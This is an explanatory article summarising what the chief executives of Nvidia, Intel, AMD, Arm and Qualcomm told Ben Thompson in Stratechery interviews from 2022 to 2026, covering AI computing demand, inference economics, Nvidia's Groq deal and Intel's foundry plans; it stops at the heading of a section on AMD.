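# What chip company CEOs told Ben Thompson in Stratechery interviews

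## The interviews and the chip business they describe

Stratechery is a subscription newsletter about the business strategy of technology and media companies. Ben Thompson, an American analyst, started it in 2013 and has written it full-time since 2014. He previously worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and interned at Apple, according to the site's *About* page. He lived for many years in Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from, and moved back to the United States in 2025. His weekly essays are free. Subscribers pay $15 a month for regular updates on the news and interviews with chief executives, founders and fellow analysts.

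Between February 2022 and March 2026, the series included eleven interviews with the heads of Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm. ChatGPT came out during those years, and Nvidia, until then best known for graphics cards, became the most valuable company in the world.

### Who spoke, and when

| Executive | Interviews | Post at the time | Post now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Gelsinger | February 2022; late 2023 | Chief executive of Intel | Retired from Intel, which Lip-Bu Tan now runs |
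| Jensen Huang | 28 March 2022; September 2022; 23 March 2023; May 2025; March 2026 | Chief executive of Nvidia | Same post, after resigning and returning in November 2026 |
| Cristiano Amon | 11 May 2023 | Chief executive of Qualcomm | Same post (as of June 2026) |
| Rene Haas | 11 January 2024; 26 March 2026 | Chief executive of Arm | Same post (as of March 2026) |
| Lisa Su | 6 June 2024 | Chief executive of AMD | Same post (as of December 2025) |

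The exact interview dates come from the archives Thompson keeps for each company he covers. *Arm* lists the interviews with Haas and Amon by date, and an older page of the same list has Huang's first interview. Huang's third is in *ASML*, and Su's is in another Stratechery list.

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026, but he was back on 23 November, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Sharp Tech, the podcast Thompson hosts with Andrew Sharp, called Gelsinger's departure from Intel a "sudden retirement". His successor, Tan, has since explained his plans to the podcast hosts Elad Gil and Sarah Guo. Amon was still presenting Qualcomm's products in June 2026, according to the online profile *Cristiano Amon*, and Su appeared as AMD's chief in WIRED's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Isn't Afraid of the Competition* (2025).

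The interview record has gaps. Gelsinger took over Intel in early 2021, but the 2021 posts in Stratechery's *Intel* discuss one of his keynote speeches and contain no interview. The gap for Huang matters more because it covers most of Nvidia's rise. Thompson listed the four earlier Huang interviews when he introduced the one from March 2026, and none took place between March 2023 and May 2025. Huang's view of the rise therefore comes from just before and well after that period.

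Thompson has also interviewed people in the chip business outside these five companies. In October 2025 he talked to James Proud, whose start-up Substrate wants to print chips with X-rays and compete with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and many others. On 3 December 2026 Thompson published an interview with Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, which buys chips in bulk and designs some of its own. The recent posts in Stratechery's *TSMC* section include a post on the company's earnings and an interview with an outside analyst, but no interview with a TSMC executive.

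### What the chips do

A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs largely one step after another, like the Intel or AMD chip that opens a spreadsheet on a laptop. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at once. Engineers built it to work out the color of every pixel in a video game. It later proved well suited to AI, because the models behind products like ChatGPT consist mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

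Huang calls combining the two "accelerated computing". The computationally heavy part of a program moves from the CPU to a GPU, and somebody rewrites the software to make that possible. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that algorithms written for CPUs work badly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rework them, and that programs then ran 10, 50 or 100 times faster.

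The CPU keeps whatever cannot move, and that remainder matters more than one might expect. Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s that Huang brings up in the same interview, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of a program's running time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Huang said Nvidia buys the most expensive CPUs for its systems because a slow one "holds back millions of dollars of chips." For example, suppose that 90 percent of a job moves to a GPU and runs 100 times faster there. The whole job runs only about 9 times faster, because the GPU sits idle while the CPU works through the remaining tenth. With a CPU twice as fast, the whole job would run about 17 times faster than it did originally.

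Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a software platform that the company launched about twenty years ago. It includes libraries of ready-made routines for particular fields. If a laboratory has written its chemistry simulation for CUDA, someone has to translate the code and tune it again to move it to an AMD GPU. This work makes customers slow to switch.

AI companies use GPUs for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it predicted text well, and runs inference every time someone asks ChatGPT a question. A company trains a model roughly once but pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model. By the spring of 2025, Thompson saw Nvidia's earnings as a sign that inference was taking off, according to the summaries in Stratechery's *Nvidia*.

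During inference, a model reads and produces tokens, which are small units of text or other data. The word "chipmaker" might be split into two tokens, "chip" and "maker". A model typically writes its answer one token at a time and repeats its calculations for each, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, use even more tokens. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Many of the tools agents use, such as databases, run on CPUs, which has given this older kind of chip new importance. Huang and Haas both discussed this at length in March 2026.

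### How an AI chip comes to exist

A chip design often starts with a license. Every processor runs a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set, and Arm, a British company, owns one of the two that matter most. Arm licenses its instruction set, along with finished designs for parts of a CPU, to companies that build them into their own chips. Qualcomm's phone processors and Nvidia's Grace and Vera CPUs use Arm's instruction set. The other major instruction set is x86, which Intel and AMD use and which much corporate software still requires. Arm sold no chips for most of its history, but in March 2026 it launched a CPU under its own name. Thompson greeted Arm's CEO, Rene Haas, as "just another fabless chip guy" in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*.

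A fabless company designs and sells chips but pays another company to make them in a chip factory, or fab. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are all fabless. Nvidia built its business in graphics, AMD in CPUs for personal computers and servers, and Qualcomm in phones. Their engineers describe a circuit in code, and design software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

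The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the leading one. A foundry's machines project a pattern of light onto a disc of silicon, chemicals etch the pattern in, and the cycle repeats for months, adding layer after layer. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced of the light-projecting machines, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of chemicals. Japan's role surprised Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (2025), in which Yu, who makes videos about the industry, explained the whole process.

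Foundries sell their work by process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. A newer node usually fits more transistors into the same area, and each uses less power. The name of Intel's 18A node stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 billionths of a meter, but nothing on the chip has to measure exactly that. In *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger About Intel's Progress*, from late 2023, Thompson and Gelsinger discussed 18A as a change in the kind of transistor as well as its size.

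Intel is the only one of the five that both designs chips and owns the factories that make them. That was its great strength for decades, but it then fell behind TSMC in manufacturing. Gelsinger planned to catch up while opening Intel's factories to outside customers, which would make it a foundry too.

A finished GPU still needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. For AI chips this means high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base, with connections far denser than a circuit board allows. Packaging used to be a dull part of the business, but it was the first subject in the Gelsinger transcript from late 2023.

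Server makers then build the packaged chips into racks, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the racks in data centers and rent out the computing. Nvidia has been moving toward that end of the chain and now sells whole systems with its own networking and CPUs. Huang calls such a data center an AI factory, because its product is tokens. In March 2026 he said that one drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Land, power and the building account for about $15 billion to $17 billion, and the remaining two-thirds or more pays for computing, networking and storage, which Nvidia sells.

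Governments can interrupt this chain through export controls, the rules on which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to which countries. For example, Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip to be weak enough to meet American limits on sales to China. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 too, then let them resume some months later.

### How far to trust the interviews

Thompson publishes the conversations as transcripts, usually with a note that he has lightly edited them for clarity. The editing does seem light. In March 2026 Huang said that "Amdahl's Law is over," moments after saying that Nvidia did not want to violate it. He evidently meant Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he had pronounced dead earlier in the conversation. An editor who wanted to make Huang look good would have corrected the mistake.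 The transcripts are about as good a source as there is for what an executive said in public and when.

The executives were not necessarily right. All five were promoting products, and the timing of the interviews often helped them. The March 2023 interview with Huang accompanied GTC, Nvidia's own conference. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) took place right after his keynote at Computex, a trade show in Taiwan, and in March 2026 he spoke to Thompson right after appearing on stage at GTC. Qualcomm (2023) advertised Amon's interview on its company blog.

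The five companies also buy from, invest in and compete with one another, so praise or silence about a rival can have a commercial reason. In March 2026, Thompson asked Huang whether the staying power of x86 had surprised him, and Huang said no. Six months earlier, Nvidia had made a deal with Intel, whose business depends on x86. Thompson calls the deal historic in *AMD*. Arm and Qualcomm were in court against each other when Amon gave his interview. Thompson explains in *An Interview with Qualcomm CEO Cristiano Amon* that he did not ask about the lawsuit because he assumed Amon could say little about it.

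As a policy, Thompson holds no shares in individual companies he writes about, takes no payment for opinions, pays his own way to company events and does not give paid speeches to companies he covers. The vast majority of his income comes from subscriptions. The payments company Stripe has also sponsored the newsletter since 21 October, when *Presented by Stripe* (Thompson, 2026) announced the arrangement. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) describes the sponsorship as exclusive. All eleven interviews came out before the sponsorship began.

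Thompson's opinions are a more likely source of bias than his income, and he states them openly. In Stratechery's earliest days, he urged Intel to become a foundry. He later argued for splitting the company in two, and said so in his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*. He added that he found Gelsinger's alternative compelling but was unsure Intel could carry it out. By September 2024 he was again calling for a split. He also thinks TSMC builds new factories too cautiously, a concern he discussed in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. He is friendly toward Huang, and when Huang's job was in danger in November 2026, he wrote in Stratechery's *Nvidia* that he hoped Huang would keep it.

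Thompson is friendly with Huang but still presses him on contradictions. In March 2026 Nvidia was adding technology from Groq, a maker of chips for very fast inference, to its own systems. Thompson reminded Huang that a year earlier Huang had shown a slide on which Nvidia's GPUs covered every need, from the cheapest bulk output to the quickest replies, and asked why they no longer did. Huang answered that they still covered the whole range better than anyone else's, and that Groq's design extended it at the fastest end, with some loss of total output. Thompson then asked whether Nvidia was building the product for itself and how the two chips would divide the work. He did not question the claim about competitors, so a reader who wants to test it needs other sources.

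## Jensen Huang's case that AI needs ever more computing

Huang has made much the same argument to Thompson since 2022: faster computers make AI more capable, people find more uses for it, and those uses need more computers. The uses he emphasized changed from recommendation systems and virtual worlds in 2022 to chatbots in 2023 and agents that write code by 2026.

A weak point in Huang's argument is that faster chips reduce the number needed for a given job, so chip sales grow only if the amount of work grows faster than the chips improve. He therefore has to show that people will keep finding new work for AI and that somebody will pay for it.

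### CUDA before there was a market for it

Nvidia's early graphics chips could perform only a fixed set of operations. That made them efficient, but Huang expected ordinary processors to become good enough at graphics that no one would have a reason to pay extra for Nvidia's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from March 2022, he said that adequate graphics now do come free with other chips. By then Nvidia had long since made its chips programmable so that they could do other work. The new circuits this required did nothing for existing games, and they hurt Nvidia's profit margins until programmers found a use for them.

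Nvidia repeated the bet on a larger scale with CUDA. It put CUDA into every chip it sold, from gaming cards to data center GPUs, and kept each generation compatible with the last. Huang reasoned that programmers want to write for a platform many people already own, and that the number of owners adds up only if old programs run on new chips. Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns its money on the hardware. When Thompson asked whether this was deliberate, Huang said it was, except for mistakes such as an earlier programming language called Cg. But he also said it "just so happened" that the best processor for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was an Nvidia GPU.

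Huang has been less consistent about how much CUDA protects Nvidia. In March 2023, Thompson asked about PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models, which could let programmers switch chips without touching CUDA. Huang replied that it did not matter to him whether partners used CUDA. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he attributed Nvidia's success to a loop in which more users attract more developers, whose programs attract more users. The later account fits much better with Nvidia's two decades of keeping every chip compatible.

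### The slump of 2022 and the arrival of ChatGPT

Huang was already calling data centers AI factories in March 2022. A company would feed in its data and get back software that made predictions, a process he called manufacturing intelligence. His main example was a recommender system that picks a few things to show on a phone from a trillion on the internet. He said that neural networks were doubling every six months, but didn't define what was doubling. At that rate, the starting figure would grow by a factor of about a million (2^20) in ten years, compared with 32 under Moore's law, with its doubling every two years.

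Half a year later, in Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud* (September 2022), Huang described two "fairly horrific quarters" for Nvidia. Sales of PC parts had fallen from their pandemic highs, and people who had mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were flooding the market with used GPUs. Shortages had lengthened the wait for new chips from four months to a year and a half, so Nvidia had ordered supply long before it could know what it would sell. Huang did not think he could have seen the slump coming, and he expected Nvidia to "come right back".

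In one interview with Thompson, Huang mostly promoted Omniverse, Nvidia's software for simulating virtual worlds and factories. He said less about large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, but those comments have aged better. He credited "the scaling law" with making it possible to store human knowledge in a neural network, and he thought companies could now apply AI to almost any problem. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall at a predictable rate as its builders increase its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. This is good for companies that sell computing, because their customers can expect a better model if they buy more.

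OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI’s iPhone Moment*, from March 2023, Huang reported a jump in demand for both training and inference. Cloud companies that were already training language models wanted larger ones sooner, along with the smaller models that keep them in check. Microsoft and Google were building the technology into office software, so inference demand had "gone through the roof".

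In late 2022 Nvidia wrote down the value of its unsold chips and of its commitments to buy chips that TSMC had not yet made. Thompson asked Huang why Nvidia had done this just before a boom. Huang said that Nvidia had expected a much bigger year, and that some of the supply would lose its value anyway because customers were moving from its older Ampere chips to the newer Hopper ones. Nvidia went from too much supply to too little within months, and Huang had predicted neither the surplus nor the shortage.

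At the end of that interview, Huang forecast that large language models could improve by another factor of a million within ten years. He didn't say how to measure the improvement, and less than four years have passed, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

### From the software budget to the wage bill

Huang argued in May 2025 that AI could draw on much larger budgets than software does. Companies pay for software out of their IT budgets, which he put at about $1 trillion a year worldwide. Because agents and robots do work, he expected companies to pay for them out of operating and manufacturing budgets, which he put at about $50 trillion. He said he would hire an AI agent for $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat" if it helped an engineer who earned $500,000. On those figures, the agent would pay for itself if it made the engineer 20 percent more productive.

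The example is more convincing than the $50 trillion figure. Huang offered that number as a rough guess at what the world's companies spend in total, and the size of a market doesn't show how much of it a seller will get. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Four such quarters would come to $463 billion, almost half of Huang's figure for the IT industry and less than 1 percent of his $50 trillion.

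In the same interview Huang predicted that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, would become the norm. When Thompson wondered whether people would put up with the wait, Huang said he thought agentic models could run 100,000 times faster within five years, so that "even slow thinking is fast". He cited a 40-fold gain from Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's system at the time, and perhaps another 40-fold gain from the next one. Together those would make a 1,600-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 60 to come from better models and later chips. Users would use the extra speed for longer reasoning, which is also his best reply to the objection that faster chips mean fewer chips are needed.

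By March 2026, Huang could point to coding agents as an AI product that people were paying for. He told Stratechery that few people ever paid for internet search because information alone is not worth much to them, but that they will pay for finished work, which coding agents deliver. He said that all of Nvidia's software engineers used such agents and that many had not written a line of code in a while.

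Thompson asked whether coding was a special case, since an agent can run a program and find out at once whether it works. Huang answered that an agent could also design a kitchen, compare the result with a picture of the style the customer wanted, and try again. He thought AI did better the more subjective the task was. These examples leave out a lot of office work, a gap Thompson raised when he asked about the middle ground between images, which have no right answer, and code, which does. A contract or a sales forecast can be badly wrong without anyone finding out for years. Huang replied with architecture, kitchens and living rooms, so the $50 trillion depends heavily on work he did not discuss.

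### How a data center produces tokens

A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the question, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. All of these tokens are available from the start, so a GPU can process many of them at once, and prefill's speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic the GPU can do per second. The GPU keeps the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the same text again.

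In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, but it does little arithmetic with them, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver data. Reasoning models make this stage much longer because they also generate tokens for each reasoning step they write down.

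An operator can spread the cost of decode by serving many users together. The GPU then fetches the model once for all of them, but it still has to fetch each user's own KV cache. Suppose that a model takes up 100 gigabytes, each user's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, and the memory delivers 10,000 gigabytes per second. These numbers are invented, and the sum ignores the time for arithmetic, but the pattern is real:

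| Users served together | Data fetched per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 200 GB | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 500 GB | 20 | 8,000 |

Huang told Stratechery in May 2025 that a data center has only so much electricity, so its owner needs to get the most valuable mix of tokens out of every watt. Giving each user faster replies lowers the data center's total output of tokens, a trade-off Huang presented as a curve at Nvidia's GTC conference that year. A company with millions of free users wants the higher total, while one whose customers pay a lot for quick replies has to accept a lower one.

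Nvidia's Dynamo software helps by sending prefill and decode to different GPUs. Uploading a long report and asking for one figure from it requires a lot of prefill and hardly any decode, while a one-line mathematics problem requires mostly decode. Dynamo measures the load and divides the work among the GPUs to match. Huang called it "essentially the operating system of an AI factory".

### Why Nvidia added Groq's chips

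In 2025 Huang used the curve to argue for buying one kind of system. He said a system that was good at only one end would stand idle whenever demand moved to the other, whereas Nvidia's GPUs could cover the whole range. Nvidia then licensed technology from Groq, whose chips are good at one end, and hired its team. When Thompson challenged him on this in March 2026, Huang stood by his claim about the GPUs.

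Huang explained the change by saying that programmers are expensive, so a company gains a lot if their coding agents work faster. He said he would "absolutely" pay for a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran ten times as fast. A system built for high total output can hardly reach that speed.

The new product divides the work more finely than Dynamo did at first. Part of decode is attention, the calculation in which a model relates the next token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of arithmetic, so Nvidia keeps it on its own GPUs and gives other parts of decode to Groq's chips. The companies announced their deal around Christmas 2025, about six months after they began working together. The deal left out Groq's cloud service, which Nvidia did not want.

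Huang also said Groq's chips are wrong for a company if two-thirds of its users pay nothing, because the chips take money and power away from serving those users. He said they make sense for a business like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, whose coding customers would pay for more tokens. This advice is a better answer to Thompson than the claim about covering the whole range. In 2026 Huang was betting that enough customers would pay for speed to keep Groq's chips busy. If they don't, his 2025 warning about idle systems, which was sound, applies to these chips too.

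### When free chips are too expensive

Huang's best-known argument against cheaper rivals, that with some designs "even free is not cheap enough," also rests on electricity. In May 2025, Thompson asked him whether efficiency mattered less in countries with plenty of power. Huang replied that a data center always has a certain size. For a site that draws one gigawatt, he assumed $30 billion for the building, power, land and operation, and $50 billion for computing, networking and storage. Chips that do half as much work per watt would need two such sites to match its output.

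His figures do not quite support that claim for a rival with half Nvidia's efficiency, which would need two sites to match one of Nvidia's. The Nvidia site costs $80 billion, and the two rival sites cost $60 billion before any equipment. The rival would therefore be cheaper if it could equip each site for less than $10 billion, a discount of 80 percent from Nvidia's equipment. With free equipment, the rival would be more expensive only if it needed more than 80/30, or about 2.7, sites.

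The middle of Huang's ranges from March 2026, $50 billion to $60 billion in all and $15 billion to $17 billion before equipment, gives a different result:

| | 2025 figures | 2026 figures (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Site without equipment | $30 billion | $16 billion |
| Nvidia equipment | $50 billion | $39 billion |
| Total | $80 billion | $55 billion |
| Left to equip two rival sites | $20 billion | $23 billion |
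| Number of sites at which free equipment breaks even | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The estimates may not count the same things. The 2025 figure included the cost of running the site, for a period Huang did not specify, and the 2026 figure apparently did not. Still, the difference matters because Nvidia charges far more for its products than they cost it. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, so it keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after paying for the products. If a cloud company designed its own chips and equipped a site for a quarter of what Nvidia would charge, it would pay $12.5 billion per site on the 2025 figures, too much to make up for chips that were half as efficient. On the 2026 figures it would pay just under $10 billion, less than the $11.5 billion at which it would break even.

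That calculation is only a rough test, because Nvidia does not earn the same margin on everything in a data center and a rival's costs may be higher. It also assumes that the rival can get more sites. If it can't, a less efficient chip leaves it with fewer tokens to sell, which strengthens Huang's case.

### What ran short, and how much Nvidia sold

In March 2026, Thompson asked Huang whether power or chip factories were holding the industry back. "You couldn't double anything, really," Huang said. Thompson suspected that chips had become a tighter limit than power. Huang said that Nvidia had planned its supply well, with a couple of hundred partners, and that he mostly wished land, power and buildings would come faster. Three years earlier, he had also named several limits. He said a data center GPU was a 70-pound machine with 35,000 parts, and a customer still had to find switches, cables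 and a building for it.

Huang has a commercial reason to prefer that answer, because a shortage of sites makes buyers want the most tokens per watt, which Nvidia advertises, while a shortage of Nvidia's chips gives them a reason to try another company's. Thompson suggested that Nvidia might be the biggest beneficiary of scarcity, and Huang attributed the company's position to its size and good planning.

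Nvidia's revenue did double, from $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. This is consistent with Huang's claim, which was about what the industry had available at the time. Revenue grew 20 percent over the previous quarter, and growth at that rate would double it in a year. Higher prices may account for some of the rise. But a limit that the industry can overcome within a year is weaker than Huang suggested.

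His forecasts of demand have held up well so far. In September 2022 he described Nvidia as almost a $10 billion-a-quarter company, and its quarterly revenue is now nearly twelve times that. Data centers supply about 93 percent of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In August, Nvidia had forecast only $108 billion for the quarter, as Lilly reported in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). It expects about $130 billion for the next quarter, a figure that includes no sales of data center computing products to China.

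### Who pays for it

Nvidia's revenue shows how much companies spend on building data centers, but not whether their customers pay enough for tokens to cover the cost, as Huang claimed they do for coding agents. Companies borrow some of the money. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable. It estimated that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

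Nvidia's revenue from other customers is growing even faster than its revenue from hyperscalers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, gives $60.1 billion of data center revenue from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Revenue from the second group had almost tripled in a year, which implies that revenue from hyperscalers grew about 70 percent.

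Critics also object to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in customers who then spend the money on its products. In August, Nvidia responded with its first forecast for a full year ahead, projecting 70 percent sales growth, as Gerut reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026). The forecast does little to address the objection, since circular deals would also raise sales. Figures on what AI companies earn from users after paying for computing would be better evidence.

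Nvidia's supply commitments are now far larger than they were in 2022. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At a gross margin of 74.8 percent, the goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments would last more than three years at that pace. Nvidia expects to grow much faster than that and use them up sooner. If demand falls instead, it will again be left with a large supply that it ordered for a bigger market.

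## Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm: other plans for chips, and dependence on Taiwan

Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm all depend heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Pat Gelsinger wanted Intel to become the alternative, and he gave Thompson enough dates and details for readers to check how the plan went.

### Gelsinger's case for keeping Intel whole

Gelsinger planned to open Intel's factories to outside customers and let Intel's own designers buy from TSMC when that suited them. He called the plan IDM 2.0, after "integrated device manufacturer", the industry's term for a company that makes the chips it designs. In February 2022 he told Stratechery that he had settled the question of splitting Intel before he took the job. He had written to the directors that they should hire "a PE kind of guy", meaning someone from private equity, if they wanted a split. All of them backed his plan.

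Gelsinger's main evidence was AMD's history. AMD gave up its factories in 2008 and expected GlobalFoundries, the company that took them over, to keep making its most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries fell behind, and by Gelsinger's count AMD needed eleven years to recover, which it did by relying on TSMC. TSMC had become good enough because Apple gave it huge orders and pushed it to improve. Gelsinger wanted Intel's own designers to do the same for Intel's factories. They would use the first, troublesome version of each new manufacturing technology, and most outside customers would get the refined one.

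Lisa Su drew a different lesson from the same events in Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, from June 2024. She said GlobalFoundries never had the scale to make the most advanced chips, and that both it and AMD were better off once it stopped trying. AMD could then take risks with its designs because it knew TSMC's manufacturing was solid.

Intel's foundry also had a problem with scale. In late 2023, Gelsinger told Stratechery that a new foundry needs seven or eight years to fill its factories, and that Intel's factories would still be making mostly Intel's own chips at the end of the decade, even if the foundry did much better than he expected. The foundry therefore depended on sales of Intel's x86 CPUs, which were losing ground to AMD and to Arm-based designs. Thompson suggested that Intel's design business might now be holding back its manufacturing.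 Gelsinger replied that Intel had to build better CPUs, and admitted that its designers could once "screw up and still win" because its factories were ahead.

Huang thought paying for a factory was easy but running a foundry was "nearly impossible". "A fab is $10 billion. So what?" he told Stratechery in September 2022. TSMC had tuned a manufacturing process for Nvidia's GPUs and handled changing orders from about 3,000 companies.

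Gelsinger knew that Intel lacked this skill. He often said that outside customers had asked for data on transistors at very low voltages. Intel's own designers would have wanted this data too but could not get it from the factories, which now had to provide it. He also tried to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, partly to bring in thousands of people experienced in serving customers. China never approved the deal, and he later said that he had underestimated the tension between the United States and China.

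### Five nodes in four years

To catch up with TSMC, Gelsinger promised five process nodes in four years. Several were small steps, as Thompson pointed out, and Intel meant to learn from each before the next:

| Node | What was new | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Little; it was the last node without extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints finer patterns | Get it into production |
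| Intel 4 | EUV | A first PC chip |
| Intel 3 | Refinements of Intel 4 | Large server chips |
| 20A | A new transistor, and power wiring on the back of the chip | A trial on a smaller PC chip |
| 18A | The same two changes, ready for large volumes | PCs, servers and outside customers |

Gelsinger was most excited about the new wiring, PowerVia. An advanced chip has fifteen to twenty layers of metal above its transistors. The top layers mostly carry power, which has to get down to the transistors past the wires that carry signals. PowerVia moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. The power wires can then be thicker, so less voltage is lost, and the signal wires have more room. Gelsinger said this also made chips easier to design, an advantage for a foundry trying to win customers from TSMC.

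In the new transistor, RibbonFET, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds thin ribbons of silicon. In the older FinFET design, the gate covers only three sides of an upright fin. Gelsinger thought Intel was years ahead on power wiring but called the transistor "more of a horse race", because TSMC and Samsung were developing their own versions.

Thompson reminded Gelsinger that TSMC expected N3P, an improved version of its older technology, to beat Intel's 18A on power, performance and area. Gelsinger did not dispute that N3P was a good node. He compared it to the last generation of fuel-injection engines and 18A to the electric car, and expected customers to consider Intel once they had finished their 3-nanometer designs. He also cited praise from Arm's engineers, who were preparing their designs for 18A. More than two years later, Rene Haas told Thompson that Arm had done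 the work but nobody had yet built an Arm-based chip on 18A.

### Subsidies and the price of leaving Taiwan

The 2022 CHIPS Act subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Gelsinger said that a new $30 billion plant in America or Europe had a 30 to 40 percent cost disadvantage against Asia, and that without subsidies his shareholders should tell him to build in Asia. If the gap applies to construction, it is roughly $7 billion to $9 billion per plant.

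Thompson thought the money might do more good elsewhere. Carmakers had run out of simple, older chips, which came largely from Taiwan and China. Gelsinger answered that a factory takes seven years to reach full operation, and by then designers would have moved to newer nodes. He said "let's not shoot behind the duck". His answer addresses future demand, but it does little for a carmaker that loses its supply next year.

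In 2022 he called a Western foundry his "trump card" because he expected customers to become less comfortable with having both their main and their backup supplier in Asia. The other executives did want a backup. Huang told Stratechery in March 2023 that plants outside Taiwan cost more, but that a large company has to pay for resilience just as it pays for spare power and storage. Two months later, Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon said natural disasters alone were reason enough to spread factories around the world. Qualcomm already used both TSMC and Samsung to make its high-end phone chips.

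But wanting a backup did not make them Intel's customers. Amon said he would consider Intel once its technology could compete with TSMC's and Samsung's. Asked whether AMD would ever use Intel's factories, Su said she was "very happy with our manufacturing relationships right now." TSMC was also building in Arizona, where Huang had attended a ceremony in late 2022. American companies could therefore get some protection without changing suppliers, which gave Gelsinger less of an advantage than he thought.

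### Intel since Gelsinger

At the end of the 2023 interview, Gelsinger said he was halfway through a five-year journey. He left Intel about a year later, on 1 December 2024. By then Intel had dropped 20A before mass production to concentrate on 18A, so it used four of the five promised nodes commercially.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded the company in subsidies. By Gelsinger's figures, that would close the cost gap for about one plant. A month later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Intel would build x86 CPUs for Nvidia's data center systems, as well as PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. The deal supported Intel's CPU business but did not commit Nvidia to having Intel manufacture its GPUs.

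Lip-Bu Tan said on 18 November 2026 that Intel's foundry had signed its first outside customer for 18A, as Rojas reported in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026). Intel had already named Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, as an outside customer for 18A in 2023, so that arrangement apparently never became a production contract. The new customer, which Tan did not name, will use an improved version, 18A-P. Intel has been making trial quantities since June, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, and has not disclosed the size of the deal or when mass production will start. It is hard to call the deal a commercial success yet.

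The same day, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips it designs. Gelsinger had called advanced packaging "a big on-ramp" to the foundry business in 2023, because customers could have TSMC make their chips and still pay Intel to assemble them. This forecast has held up better than his hopes for 18A, though a named customer took three years to appear.

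Gelsinger may also have been right to want spare capacity. In 2022 he said he would "lust for the day" when Intel had a spare factory, because he could use it to win sales from AMD, take outside orders or bring work back from TSMC. Intel later canceled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity, as James described in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026). But Intel under Gelsinger did not have the money to build ahead of demand. He told Thompson that he had wanted to cut the dividend as soon as he arrived, and that this would have left Intel with another $6 billion.

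### AMD's case against a single supplier

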